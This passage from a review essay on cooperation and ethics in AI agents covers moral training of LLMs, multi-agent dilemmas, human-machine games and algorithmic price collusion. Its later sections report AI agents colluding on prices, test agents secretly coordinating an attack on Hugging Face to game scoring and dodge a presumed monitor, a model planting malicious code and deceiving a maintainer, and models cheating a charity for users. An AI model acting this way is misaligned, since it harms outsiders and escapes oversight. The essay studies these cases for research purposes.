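Training might work better when a prompt is too weak to determine how a model behaves. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024), Tennant and colleagues extended their moral rewards to language models. The model read the state of a game such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, chose a move and received a reward based on either a utilitarian or a deontological standard. It then applied what it had learned to other, similar games.

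In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) doubt that this shows much about generalization, because training was long and the new games resembled the old one. Two-move games are similar enough that a model could do well on a new one by finding the move that corresponds to cooperation. According to *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Tennant and colleagues' research also indicates that moral constraints can make a model easier for self-interested agents to exploit, as happened to the utilitarian and kind learners in the group's earlier experiments.

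Lu and colleagues calculated the best choices for a self-interested agent and for *homo moralis* in three economic games and wrote out the reasoning behind these choices. They then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o to imitate each type, without using rewards. Before training, GPT-4o tended to cooperate more than either type would and responded little to incentives.

One of the three games is a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the other responds. If the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0 and an agent is equally likely to move first or second, each agent earns 3 when everyone cooperates as first mover and returns cooperation as second. If everyone cooperates as first mover but defects in reply, each averages 2.5. A fully moral *homo moralis* therefore returns cooperation. Its reply to a defector doesn't affect what it would earn if everyone used its strategy, because nobody would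 defect first. Any remaining self-interest is then enough to make it retaliate. The formula, which made a fully moral agent cooperate unconditionally in the simultaneous game, therefore produces something close to tit for tat here.

The trained models chose more consistently than the original GPT-4o and in line with the preferences they had learned. Lu and colleagues then tested them on problems unlike the training games, including the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save in an accident. Both models' answers favoured saving the larger number of people. In questions about buying such a car, the self-interested model's stated willingness to buy one fell if family members would be at risk, while the moral model's answer did not depend on who the passengers were. The original GPT-4o consistently favoured others over itself.

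The other new problem was setting prices in competition with another seller. The moral model's formula favours cartel-like prices, but the model charged less than the self-interested one, and less than the competitive price when the prompt emphasised competition. These lower prices would benefit customers, but they suggest that the model had learned a general idea of decent behaviour rather than the preference its designers had calculated, so the designers could not have predicted its behaviour from the formula.

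An and Du trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on written dilemmas instead of games. In one dilemma, a soldier finds a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, had labelled killing him as the utilitarian choice and sparing him as the choice of both deontology and virtue ethics. An and Du trained Qwen on 119 dilemmas on which the three theories disagreed and tested it on another 50. The model earned 3 points for choosing the action that matched its assigned theory and lost 1 for choosing the other. It could also earn up to 2 points for using words associated with that theory in its reasoning, so a wrong choice earned at most 1 point in total, less than a right choice without any of those words.

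| Theory | Score before training | Best score during training |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.21 | 0.96 |
| Deontology | 0.21 | 0.66 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.59 | 0.59 |

These scores measure how closely the model's choices match each theory relative to the other two, and the three scores add up to 1, so they are not success rates. An and Du also used the same 50 test dilemmas to pick the best point in training, which inflates the results. The deontological score peaked halfway through training and then fell, and training for virtue ethics never improved on the starting score.

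Even so, the utilitarian model applied its theory to dilemmas it had not seen, and the test prompt did not mention any theory. It had learned to respond to written dilemmas with the choices that Claude attributed to utilitarians. The experiment did not test whether the model would also give up its own points in a repeated game.

### Hundreds of agents

Most of these experiments involve two agents. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for a whole game in advance. This let the researchers run very large groups without calling a model in every round. Each model described a strategy in words and then turned it into a computer program, and together they wrote 9,216 programs. Half the prompts used words such as "altruistic" to ask for a strategy that served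 the group, and the other half asked for one that served the agent itself. A developer can read such a program before using it, which is not possible when a model makes a new decision each round.

The programs played three games of 20 rounds, in groups of up to 256. They were anonymous and saw only how many agents had cooperated in the previous round:

- In the public goods game, each agent keeps 1 point or contributes it. The contributions double and everyone gets an equal share.
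- In the collective-risk dilemma, each agent again keeps or contributes 1 point, and everyone receives 2 points if at least half of them contribute.
- In the common-pool game, agents take a small or a large share of a resource that grows back more slowly the more they deplete it.

When most of a group's programs came from selfish prompts, the group usually did badly, but results varied by model. In the public goods game, groups of Gemini's selfish programs still did fairly well, while GPT's came close to the worst possible result. Groups made up entirely of group-minded programs could also fall short. In the common-pool game, groups of 64 such programs from Gemini achieved only about half of what was possible.

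Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an attitude and tended to copy others with higher payoffs. The table shows where the population settled. Welfare runs from 0% for the lowest possible total payoff to 100% for the highest.

| Game | Group-minded users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Group-minded users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
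| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Selfish attitudes took over in large groups even though the pressure to imitate was mild. A user with the worst possible payoff who met one with the best possible payoff would copy the other user only 73% of the time.

Group size also changes the incentives. For each point contributed to the public goods game, a contributor gets back half a point in a group of four but only 0.03 points in a group of 64, so the net loss nearly doubles. In the common-pool game, one agent that takes too much in the first round leaves the resource at 84% of its full size in a group of four and at 99% in a group of 64. A selfish agent therefore has much less reason to hold back in the larger group, and cooperation could collapse there even if the models were no less moral.

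In the collective-risk dilemma, the simulated population did no better than a group of 64 in which nobody ever contributed. Welfare in such a group would be 24%, because everyone would keep their own points. The simulated population did not exceed this because some agents contributed without reaching the threshold. More cooperation is not always better in this game, since total payoff is highest when exactly half the agents contribute. The group-minded programs often contributed more than that.

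Reputation could not help these agents, because they could not tell one another apart. Willis and colleagues suggest adding reputations, communication or limits on what agents may do, and note that research on such measures for language models is at an early stage. The theory of indirect reciprocity explains how reputations could work, but it assumes that agents consistently apply a rule for judging others, which may not be true of models whose choices depend on the layout of a prompt.

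### Favouring one's own side

Ye and colleagues also ran a simulation that is relevant to whether agents favour their own group. They placed 100 agents on a social network, gave each a fixed opinion about regulating AI, and let them post, repost and reply for 15 rounds. Then they changed only the layout of each agent's profile, from bullet points to prose.

GPT-5.2 chose the same type of action under both layouts 99.7% of the time, but the same target only 55% of the time. With prose profiles, it directed about 5 percentage points more of its interactions at agents with different opinions, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash directed about 7 points fewer at them. Making agents active more often increased the share of interactions within the same camp by 3 to 7 points for all four models.

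These numbers measure attention rather than favouritism in the moral sense. An agent may reply to an opponent to attack them, and may repost an ally's message without giving up anything. Still, the simulation shows that the format of the profiles could change how much a model appears to favour its own side in a test.

### Familiar games, imaginary stakes and moral scores

The prisoner's dilemma is among the most discussed games, and one of Ye and colleagues' prompts named it. A model that plays tit for tat may therefore be reproducing a strategy from its training data rather than responding to its partner. Business stories make the game harder to recognise, but they introduce other associations, such as how chief executives behave in fiction. Neither kind of test shows what the model would do in an unfamiliar situation with no standard answer.

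The stakes are also imaginary. Nobody loses privacy when a model playing John decides to train on private emails, and a model that goes bankrupt in the story loses nothing. This could bias results in either direction. A model might defect because it treats the exercise as a game, or cooperate because it gives up nothing by being generous. Han and colleagues' results make extrapolating to real stakes especially hard, since even the size of the imaginary stakes changed what the models did.

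Technical choices can also affect the scores. Ye and colleagues and Han and colleagues both recorded a model's answer as defection if they still could not interpret it after asking again. Han and colleagues kept such cases to at most 2% of answers in each batch, so these cases cannot explain the large differences between models.

The hardest problem is that the scores usually assume that cooperation is moral. In the public goods version of the business scenarios, the players' payments are split equally between them, with nothing added. If John pays in 93 and Kate pays nothing, each receives 46.5. Paying in therefore transfers money from one player to the other without increasing their total. An agent that maximised the total payoff would have no reason to contribute, and neither would one that asked what it would earn if both did the same. The reason to contribute is to keep the promise made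 in the contract, or to protect the users and the environment that the payments are meant to help, and the payoffs include neither.

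## Experiments and surveys with people

Anthropologists have examined whether people around the world share the assumption that cooperation is moral. Experimenters have paired people with programs to see how people treat programs that exploit them or are kind to them, and what people ask programs to do on their behalf.

### Whether people regard cooperation as moral

Morality as cooperation, a theory that some writers hope will extend to advanced AI, holds that human morality is a collection of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) derive seven types of moral conduct from the theory: helping relatives, helping one's group, reciprocating, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting others' property. Of these, tit for tat is an example only of reciprocating.

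In this theory, "cooperation" covers more than it does in a two-move game. When two animals want the same food, both avoid injury if the weaker one gives way. The theory counts this as cooperation, and it corresponds to the outcome in Chicken that gives one agent 5 and the other 1. The theory predicts that people will admire both the bravery of those who stand their ground and the deference of those who yield. It also ties fairness to power, predicting that bargaining will produce equal shares only between parties of equal strength.

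Curry and colleagues tested the theory on written descriptions of 60 societies worldwide. They collected 3,460 paragraphs, mostly about ethics and norms, and looked for signs that people considered any of the seven types of conduct good or bad. They found 962 such cases, and in 961 of them people considered the conduct good. In the remaining case, an ethnographer reported that the Chuuk of the Pacific admired open theft as a show of dominance, although seven other paragraphs described the Chuuk as approving of respect for property.

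This is good evidence that people rarely condemn these seven types of conduct, but the method made positive results easy to get. Coders could count the mere mention of "property rights" as approval. They also disagreed at first about which paragraphs praised fair division, because an independent coder had included sharing in general. They resolved the disagreement by discussion. The average society had evidence for only 4.4 of the seven types.

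The study suggests that people nearly always consider cooperation moral, but it doesn't show that everything they consider moral is cooperation. It therefore doesn't support the conclusion of a popular article published by TVOL (2018) that morality is "always and everywhere a cooperative phenomenon". The coders looked only for the seven types of cooperation and found them in 761 paragraphs. The other 78% of paragraphs might contain many other moral rules or none at all.

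Curry and colleagues see no clear connection between purity and cooperation, and predict that purity is not a distinct part of morality. Yet many people believe that eating certain foods is wrong even when it affects nobody else.

For artificial agents, a more serious gap is how to treat those who cannot reciprocate. The theory explains why people care for a frail relative, because evolution favours helping those who share one's genes, but programs have no genes. It can also explain why thieves who loyally help each other rob a bank are acting wrongly, because they damage a larger system of cooperation. It gives less reason to help a stranger who will never be able to contribute to any such system. The ethnographers recorded ample praise for generosity, but Curry and colleagues often couldn't tell who had received the gifts. They had to leave those cases out, including some of the evidence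 most relevant to outsiders.

### Playing against extortionate and generous programs

People who approve of cooperation may still refuse to cooperate with a partner who takes too much. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 students each play 60 rounds against a program, without telling them what kind of opponent they faced. Half played against an extortioner of the kind Press and Dyson discovered, and the other half played against its generous counterpart. A student would have earned the most against either program by always cooperating.

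The students cooperated with extortionate programs in 34% of rounds and with generous programs in 68%. Extortionate programs earned more than their partners, but generous programs earned over 18% more than extortionate ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortionate program never cooperated. A student who cooperated 10 percentage points less often with one of the stronger extortionate programs earned about 1.1 cents less per round and reduced the program's earnings by 2.9 cents.

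Hilbe and colleagues describe this as costly punishment, motivated at least partly by fairness. But the students may not have meant to punish anyone. They cooperated 81% of the time after their partner cooperated and 22% after it defected. Someone with this habit will soon cooperate consistently with a generous program. An extortionate program defects so often that the same person may never discover that cooperating with it would raise their own payoff.

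Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, tested whether people learn this if they have more time and know they are playing a machine. They divided 256 students into eight groups of 32 and used payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The programs played threefold versions of extortion and generosity. Games lasted about 60 or 500 rounds, and only half the students knew their opponent was a program.

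The extortionate program earned more than the generous one only in the long games in which students knew they were playing a program. In those games, the extortionate program averaged 2.94 points a round and the generous program 2.26. Their human partners would have averaged about 1.65 and 2.75 points, respectively, according to the equations that define the two strategies. Students cooperated with both programs at similar rates, 68% and 65%. Their cooperation with the extortionate program rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. When students did not know they were playing a program, the generous program earned more in both short and long games.

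Wang and colleagues suggest that people are less likely to demand fairness from a machine. But they had told these students that the program's strategy was fixed, so punishing it could not change how it played. They leave open whether people would treat a human with a fixed strategy the same way. Under either explanation, a company can't count on its customers to make extortion unprofitable once they know they are dealing with software.

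Wang, Wan and Wang (2018), in *Using experimental game theory to transit human values to ethical AI*, propose such games as a test of an algorithm's ethics. They call the generous program ethical because the most either side can earn is 3, which is fair and efficient. They call the extortioner unethical because the most it can earn is almost twice its partner's maximum. These verdicts are plausible, but they rest on earnings limits set by the programs' own probabilities and on the researchers' preference for fair and efficient outcomes, not on how anyone played. If the researchers had judged the programs by how often people cooperated with them, the extortioner would have done as well as the generous program in the long games with informed students.

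Wang, Wan and Wang propose measuring human values in a trust game and building them into machines. The first player can end the game with $10 for each player or trust the second player, who can then take $25 and leave the first player $15, or take $40 and leave nothing. In earlier experiments, 46 of 98 first players trusted the second player, and 31 of those 46 second players took the $25. From these rates, they calculate that being trustworthy is worth about $7 to the second player.

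An AI that valued sharing at an extra $7 would betray everyone who trusted it, because sharing would be worth $32 ($25 plus $7) and keeping everything would be worth $40. The $7 figure is too low because the calculation credits second players with it even when nobody has trusted them. The people who shared gave up $15 each ($40 minus $25).

### Exploiting a machine that cooperates

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) studied how people treat a machine that is kind to them. Participants in the United States each played one game for points worth 2 cents apiece, and they knew whether their partner was a person or an AI agent. The AI agents cooperated about as often as people had in the same position.

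In one of the games, another trust game, the first player could end the game with 30 points each or trust the second player, who then chose between 70 points each and 100 for themselves with nothing for their partner. In a longer game called Reciprocity, the partner had taken a risk purely to benefit the participant, who then chose between $1 each and $2 for themselves with nothing for the partner. The Japanese figures come from a later study.

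| Game | US: cooperated with a person | US: with an AI | Japan: with a person | Japan: with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | – | – |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | – | – |
| Reciprocity, last move | 43% | 22% | – | – |

The American gap is largest in the trust game, where participants knew that their partner had already cooperated. It is much smaller in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken. Karpus and colleagues used one-sided tests because they had predicted the direction of the effect. With two-sided tests, the differences in those two games would narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold.

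People exploited the AI when they gained by it, and in the Reciprocity game they felt less guilty about this than about exploiting a person. Distrust does not explain the results, since 83% of second players in the trust game expected an AI to cooperate and 79% expected a person to. A desire to beat machines does not explain them either, since few participants in the Stag Hunt accepted 50 points instead of 100 to finish 50 points ahead of a cooperative AI.

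People who exploited the machine may not have wronged anyone, since taking 100 points instead of 70 harms no one if the machine has no interests and nobody else receives its points. In follow-up experiments, however, Karpus and colleagues told half the participants that the AI earned money for the institution it represented, and people still readily exploited it in the trust game. When an agent works for a particular user, exploiting it takes something from that person, but Karpus and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test such a case.

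In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan. They had predicted that people there would exploit machines too, perhaps to a lesser degree, but found no significant difference between how participants treated AI agents and people. A small difference remains possible, since second players in the trust game cooperated somewhat less with an AI. The difference between Japan and the United States was statistically clear in the trust game but not in the prisoner's dilemma. People who had exploited a cooperative AI rated their guilt, on average, at 2.5 out of 6 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States.

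How people ought to treat machines depends on whether they can wrong the machine itself or someone it represents, which the choices people made in either country can't settle. The experiments do show what conduct people reward, and this affects whether cooperation serves a machine's own goal. In the trust game, a first player can end the game and get 30 points, or trust the second player and get 70 if that player shares and nothing otherwise. Trusting therefore yields more on average if over 43% of second players share. At the rates in the table, an AI that trusted everyone would average 39 points in Japan and 24 in the United States, so a self-interested AI that learned from experience would stop trusting Americans.

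### Handing the choice to an agent

People also interact through machines that act for them. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022), groups of six had to prevent a shared loss. Each person started with 40 units and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group contributed at least 120 in total, everyone kept what they had left. If not, they had a 90% chance of losing it all. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) found in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* that most language models contribute about an equal share in this game at any level of risk.

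Some people played for themselves, while others made one decision at the start, either picking one of five programs or setting the rules for their own program. In another version, three people played alongside three programs taken from earlier successful groups.

| Who played | Groups | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12 | 67% |
| Programs that people picked | 15 | 87% |
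| Programs that people customised | 8 | 88% |
| Three people and three programs | 16 | 69% |

The samples were small. Altogether, 20 of the 23 groups that delegated succeeded, compared with 8 of the 12 that did not delegate, and a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in five. Payoffs also varied more when people delegated. Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that delegating commits people to a plan, so they can't abandon it later out of fear that others will let them down. Most participants said they would still rather play for themselves next time.

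In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) reported a much less encouraging result. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned 1 cent for each point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so a participant who reported ten sixes would gain 25 cents by lying. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had a program report them, and instructed the program by writing a rule for each possible roll, choosing one of three sets of training examples, or turning a dial with seven settings from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 597 and 801 people, and got very similar results.

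| How people reported | Honest | Honest if they had chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| By themselves | 95% | – |
| Through exact rules | About 75% | Almost never |
| Through training examples | About 50% | 33% |
| Through the dial | About 15% | 14% |

Köbis and colleagues attribute the decline to how easily people could get the program to cheat without telling it exactly what to do. The last column is a reason for caution in comparing the percentages, because only one of the seven dial settings counted as honest. But the main findings also held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of counting honest people.

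The two studies differ most in what serves a person's self-interest. In the collective-risk game, if the other five members contribute their fair share, 100 units in total, someone who contributes the remaining 20 keeps 20 for certain. Someone who contributes nothing has only a 10% chance of keeping 40, worth 4 on average. Contributing is therefore in a person's own interest as long as the others do their part, and the main obstacle is fear that they won't. In the die-roll task, lying always earns more, whatever anyone else does, and the main restraint is that people dislike seeing themselves as liars. Delegation may weaken both the fear and the restraint, which would explain why it helps in the first task and does harm in the second.

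The instructions also differed between the collective-risk game and the die-roll task. Each program in the collective-risk game followed an explicit rule, so nobody could leave the selfish details to the machine. This difference can't fully explain the results, because honesty in the die-roll task fell by about 20 percentage points even when people had to write exact rules.

In a third experiment, *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, people could secretly let a language model make their decisions in games. They often did, but this did not lower payoffs. When people knew a model had made their partner's decision, they were about as generous whether the partner had chosen to delegate or the model had taken over at random, so choosing to delegate did not seem to damage a person's standing with their partner.

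Köbis and colleagues also compared human and machine agents that received written instructions. People asked machines and humans for about the same amount of cheating in the die-roll task, and asked machines for only slightly more in a second task, where participants reported earnings subject to a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. When told to cheat as much as possible, human agents complied in roughly 25% to 40% of cases, although refusing lost them money, whereas the language models complied in about 95% of cases in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task.

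A model that underreports income for its user cooperates fully with the user and takes money from a charity that has no part in the exchange. The researchers tried to prevent such cheating by adding a reminder to the instructions. In the die-roll task, GPT-4 mostly refused to cheat when given a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 still usually cheated unless the user's message ended with an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls.

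## Observed cases of cooperation that harms outsiders

Agents in a group can share what they know, keep their promises and forgive one another's mistakes while harming someone outside the group, just as a language model can cheat a charity on its user's behalf. A definition of ethical behaviour therefore has to specify whose interests count, as well as how an agent should treat its partners. Competition law has dealt with this problem for over a century, because customers pay more when sellers cooperate on prices.

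### Sellers that keep prices high

Software for setting petrol prices became widely available in Germany in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied how it affected stations' margins, the difference between retail and wholesale prices. They had detailed price records but no list of the stations that used the software, so they looked for abrupt changes in how often a station adjusted its price, by how much, and how fast it reacted to a nearby rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed at about the same time.

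Stations that adopted the software may also differ from other stations in ways that affect margins, such as having better managers. To account for this, the economists predicted each station's adoption from how widely its brand had adopted the software, which depends more on headquarters than on local conditions.

Margins rose only at stations that had competitors. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station had adopted the software. A 2020 version of the study put the increase at 9% for stations with competitors and at 28% in two-station markets where both had adopted. Margins in those two-station markets began to rise only about a year after both adopted. If the software had only predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too, so the pattern suggests that the programs gradually learned not to undercut one another. The economists inferred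 this from prices because they could not inspect the programs.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) showed how pricing algorithms could collude in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. In their simulated market, two sellers offer similar products that each cost 1 to supply. Under ordinary competition both would charge about 1.47, and a cartel would charge about 1.92. The table applies their demand formula to a simplified version in which these are the only two prices. The figures are per 100 potential buyers, and the buyers' gain is what their purchases are worth to them minus what they pay.

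| Prices | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | 33.7 | 33.7 | 32.7 |
| First high, second low | 11.8 | 36.8 | 59.0 |
| Both low | 22.3 | 22.3 | 71.5 |

For the sellers, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which charging the high price is the cooperative move. Permanent retaliation can sustain mutual cooperation if δ is at least (36.8 − 33.7)/(36.8 − 22.3), or about 0.21. If we count only the sellers, the total, worst-off and full universalization standards all favour mutual cooperation. But by cooperating, the sellers gain about 23 between them while the buyers lose about 39. Once we include the buyers, the total is highest when both sellers defect.

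In one experiment, two reinforcement learners chose among 15 prices and saw only the prices from the previous round. They could not communicate, and nobody had told them to collude. They typically earned 70–90% of the extra profit that a cartel would make. They also combined retaliation with forgiveness, a mixture that Axelrod's readers took for moral advice. When the researchers forced one learner to cut its price once, the other cut its price too, and both then returned to high prices over the next few rounds.

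The learners needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to reach this point, and the effect weakened with more sellers. Four sellers kept 56% of the extra profit, compared with 85% for two. Language models don't need such long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices in a similar market for 300 rounds. The prompts asked for long-run profit and did not mention collusion, yet prices settled above the competitive level. Prices were lower, but still above the competitive level, when the prompt pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually brings more sales. The agents' written plans mentioned avoiding price wars more often under the prompt that led to higher prices.

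*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) proved that prices can approach the monopoly level even if neither seller's program can retaliate. This happens when one seller uses a standard type of learning algorithm and the other chooses a profitable pricing policy against it. A rule against threats would therefore not be enough to protect buyers.

Agents can also collude openly. The testing company Andon Labs (2026) reported in *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* that Claude Opus 4.6, running a simulated vending machine, proposed to its competitors that they all charge the same prices, and the competitors then raised theirs. The model also steered them towards expensive suppliers, so it cooperated with them only as far as it profited.

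Sellers may be able to coordinate prices through one shared system, without separate agents. The US Department of Justice accused RealPage, whose software recommends rents, of using landlords' private data to help them avoid competing. In a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage accepted limits on its use of such data without admitting wrongdoing.

### A coordinated attack on an outside company

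An incident in July 2026 suggests that agents less selfish than colluding sellers, who cooperate for profit, can be just as dangerous to outsiders. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks and intended each to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them had discovered a way to communicate. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two of the investigators work for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research.

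A flaw in the test made some of the tasks impossible, and agents given those tasks looked for another way to pass. They broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the test was scored. They were trying to get around a second program that they believed would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI had not included any such check.

The agents cooperated impressively with one another. They divided up the work, passed on their notes before their time ran out, and developed conventions for vetoing one another's plans. Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding, the standard problem in public goods games, and found very few explicit trades. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own task. A few of these experiments could produce results only after the agent had stopped running, so it could not expect any later reward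 from the others. Danielson would call cooperation moral only when the agent could not expect such a reward, yet here that kind of cooperation was part of a project that harmed an outsider.

The sacrifices may have been smaller than they look. Many volunteers thought they had already spoiled their chances, and one reasoned that its "own utility" was "maybe already near zero". Others gave in to pressure from agents recruiting volunteers. Almost all the agents were copies of one research model, so their generosity is weak evidence of how they would treat strangers. The Southampton programs that beat tit for tat also sacrificed themselves for teammates.

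Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One noted that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another considered fairness to the group rather than to outsiders. In the investigators' paraphrase, it thought it might be unfair to keep a discovery from peers who had their own deadlines.

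About 500 agents did not join the attack, but this is little evidence about their ethics. Of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part. The investigators describe only one agent that refused altogether because it considered the activity malicious. Both of Aaronson's metrics would lower that agent's score for not cooperating with such a cooperative group, and neither would count the harm to Hugging Face, which was not a player in the agents' game.

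Under indirect reciprocity, third parties can protect outsiders, but here the third parties were other agents in the group. This worked once, when an agent asked whether anyone objected to its emailing a real researcher for access to data. Another agent vetoed the idea as manipulative, and the first accepted the veto. But no agent tried to alert a human to the attack. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that had considered reporting what others were doing, one of which decided that reporting was not its task.

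The evidence is stronger on what the agents did than on why they did it. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of them. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of that model, and the investigators warn that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They could not question the main model, and their remit did not include investigating whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

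### Recognising harm and doing it anyway

Perhaps agents harm outsiders because they can't tell they are doing so. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, were able to test this after a separate incident in the same month. While attempting a cybersecurity challenge, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and deceive its maintainer. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), this caused no real-world harm. During the run, the model described the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise.

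Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in a simulation. They stopped the run just before the attack and added evidence to the model's notes that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer. With about four pieces of added evidence, the model answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Even with 16 pieces, it attacked every time it was allowed to continue. When the notes also told it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

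Six of the seven models tested, all except Claude Opus 5.5, often attacked when, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

Depending on the model, only 11–57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm. The models may therefore have failed in a different way from a person who knows that an act is wrong but gives in to temptation. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad arguments. For example, it treated signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools as evidence that the maintainer was an AI. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers identified, from any model, supported the conclusion that the maintainer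 was not real. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and suspect that the motive was to complete the task, though they lacked the details of the model's training that could confirm this.

This makes it harder to decide how much blame the model deserves. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure assigns it little blame if we go by its stated belief that nobody real was involved, and a lot if we go by what it should have believed given its evidence. The second approach seems right here, since otherwise an agent could escape blame by reasoning badly.

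The same researchers then tested eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, each with an opportunity to attack someone unconnected with the task. The last column gives the main reason in each model's reasoning when it did not go through with an attack.

| Model | Attempted to deliver an attack | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
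| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 5.5 tried to deliver an attack in these challenges, but GPT-5.5 sometimes developed and tested one, which Opus 5.5 never did. Practical obstacles were the main reason GPT-5.5 went no further, so a more capable model with the same disposition might try to deliver an attack.

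Even the better reasons are hard to interpret. The newer Claude models were much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their ethics, which Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs. The newer models may therefore have behaved better because they thought they were being watched, as a purely prudent agent would. GPT-6 Astra's result is also uncertain. In 89% of runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated, so it may not have believed that anyone could be hurt.

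Models do not always act on their moral judgements, so a model's answers to moral questions are a poor guide to how it will treat outsiders during a long task. This also limits what we can conclude from training on written dilemmas, such as An and Du's, in which the model only has to choose the right answer.

Neither incident shows how often agents harm outsiders in ordinary use. Both took place during cybersecurity tests, which ask agents to break into computer systems, and the developers' usual safeguards against hacking were switched off. Estimates of how common such behaviour is also vary enormously with what one counts. UK AISI ran the original challenge 122 times with several models and found unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in ten runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these to Mythos 5, about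 21% of that model's 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a search of about 481 million transcripts, which found four other incidents of unauthorised access and nothing else as serious. But many of those transcripts came from tests and training in which the model may have had no opportunity to harm an outsider. A single incident can prove that agents are capable of something, as Arnold said of simulations, but finding out what makes it more likely requires controlled experiments.

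### Counting outsiders' losses

An obvious remedy is to include outsiders' losses in what the agent maximises. In the pricing example, suppose a seller maximises its own profit plus w times the buyers' gain. If w is above 11.4/38.8, or about 0.3, the seller would rather both sellers charged the low price than the high one. Its rival can then no longer threaten it with a price war, because it prefers low prices.

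The designer must then decide who else is affected. If the sellers are petrol stations, other people breathe the exhaust fumes and live with the effects on the climate. In the simulated market, the high price reduces sales from 94 to 73 per 100 potential buyers and lowers the combined gain of sellers and buyers by about 16. If each sale does more than about 0.75 of harm to everyone else, in units where it costs the seller 1, the cartel's price gives the highest total gain once that harm is subtracted. The sellers would deserve no credit for this, since they did not intend it, but the verdict can reverse each time the designer counts another group of outsiders.

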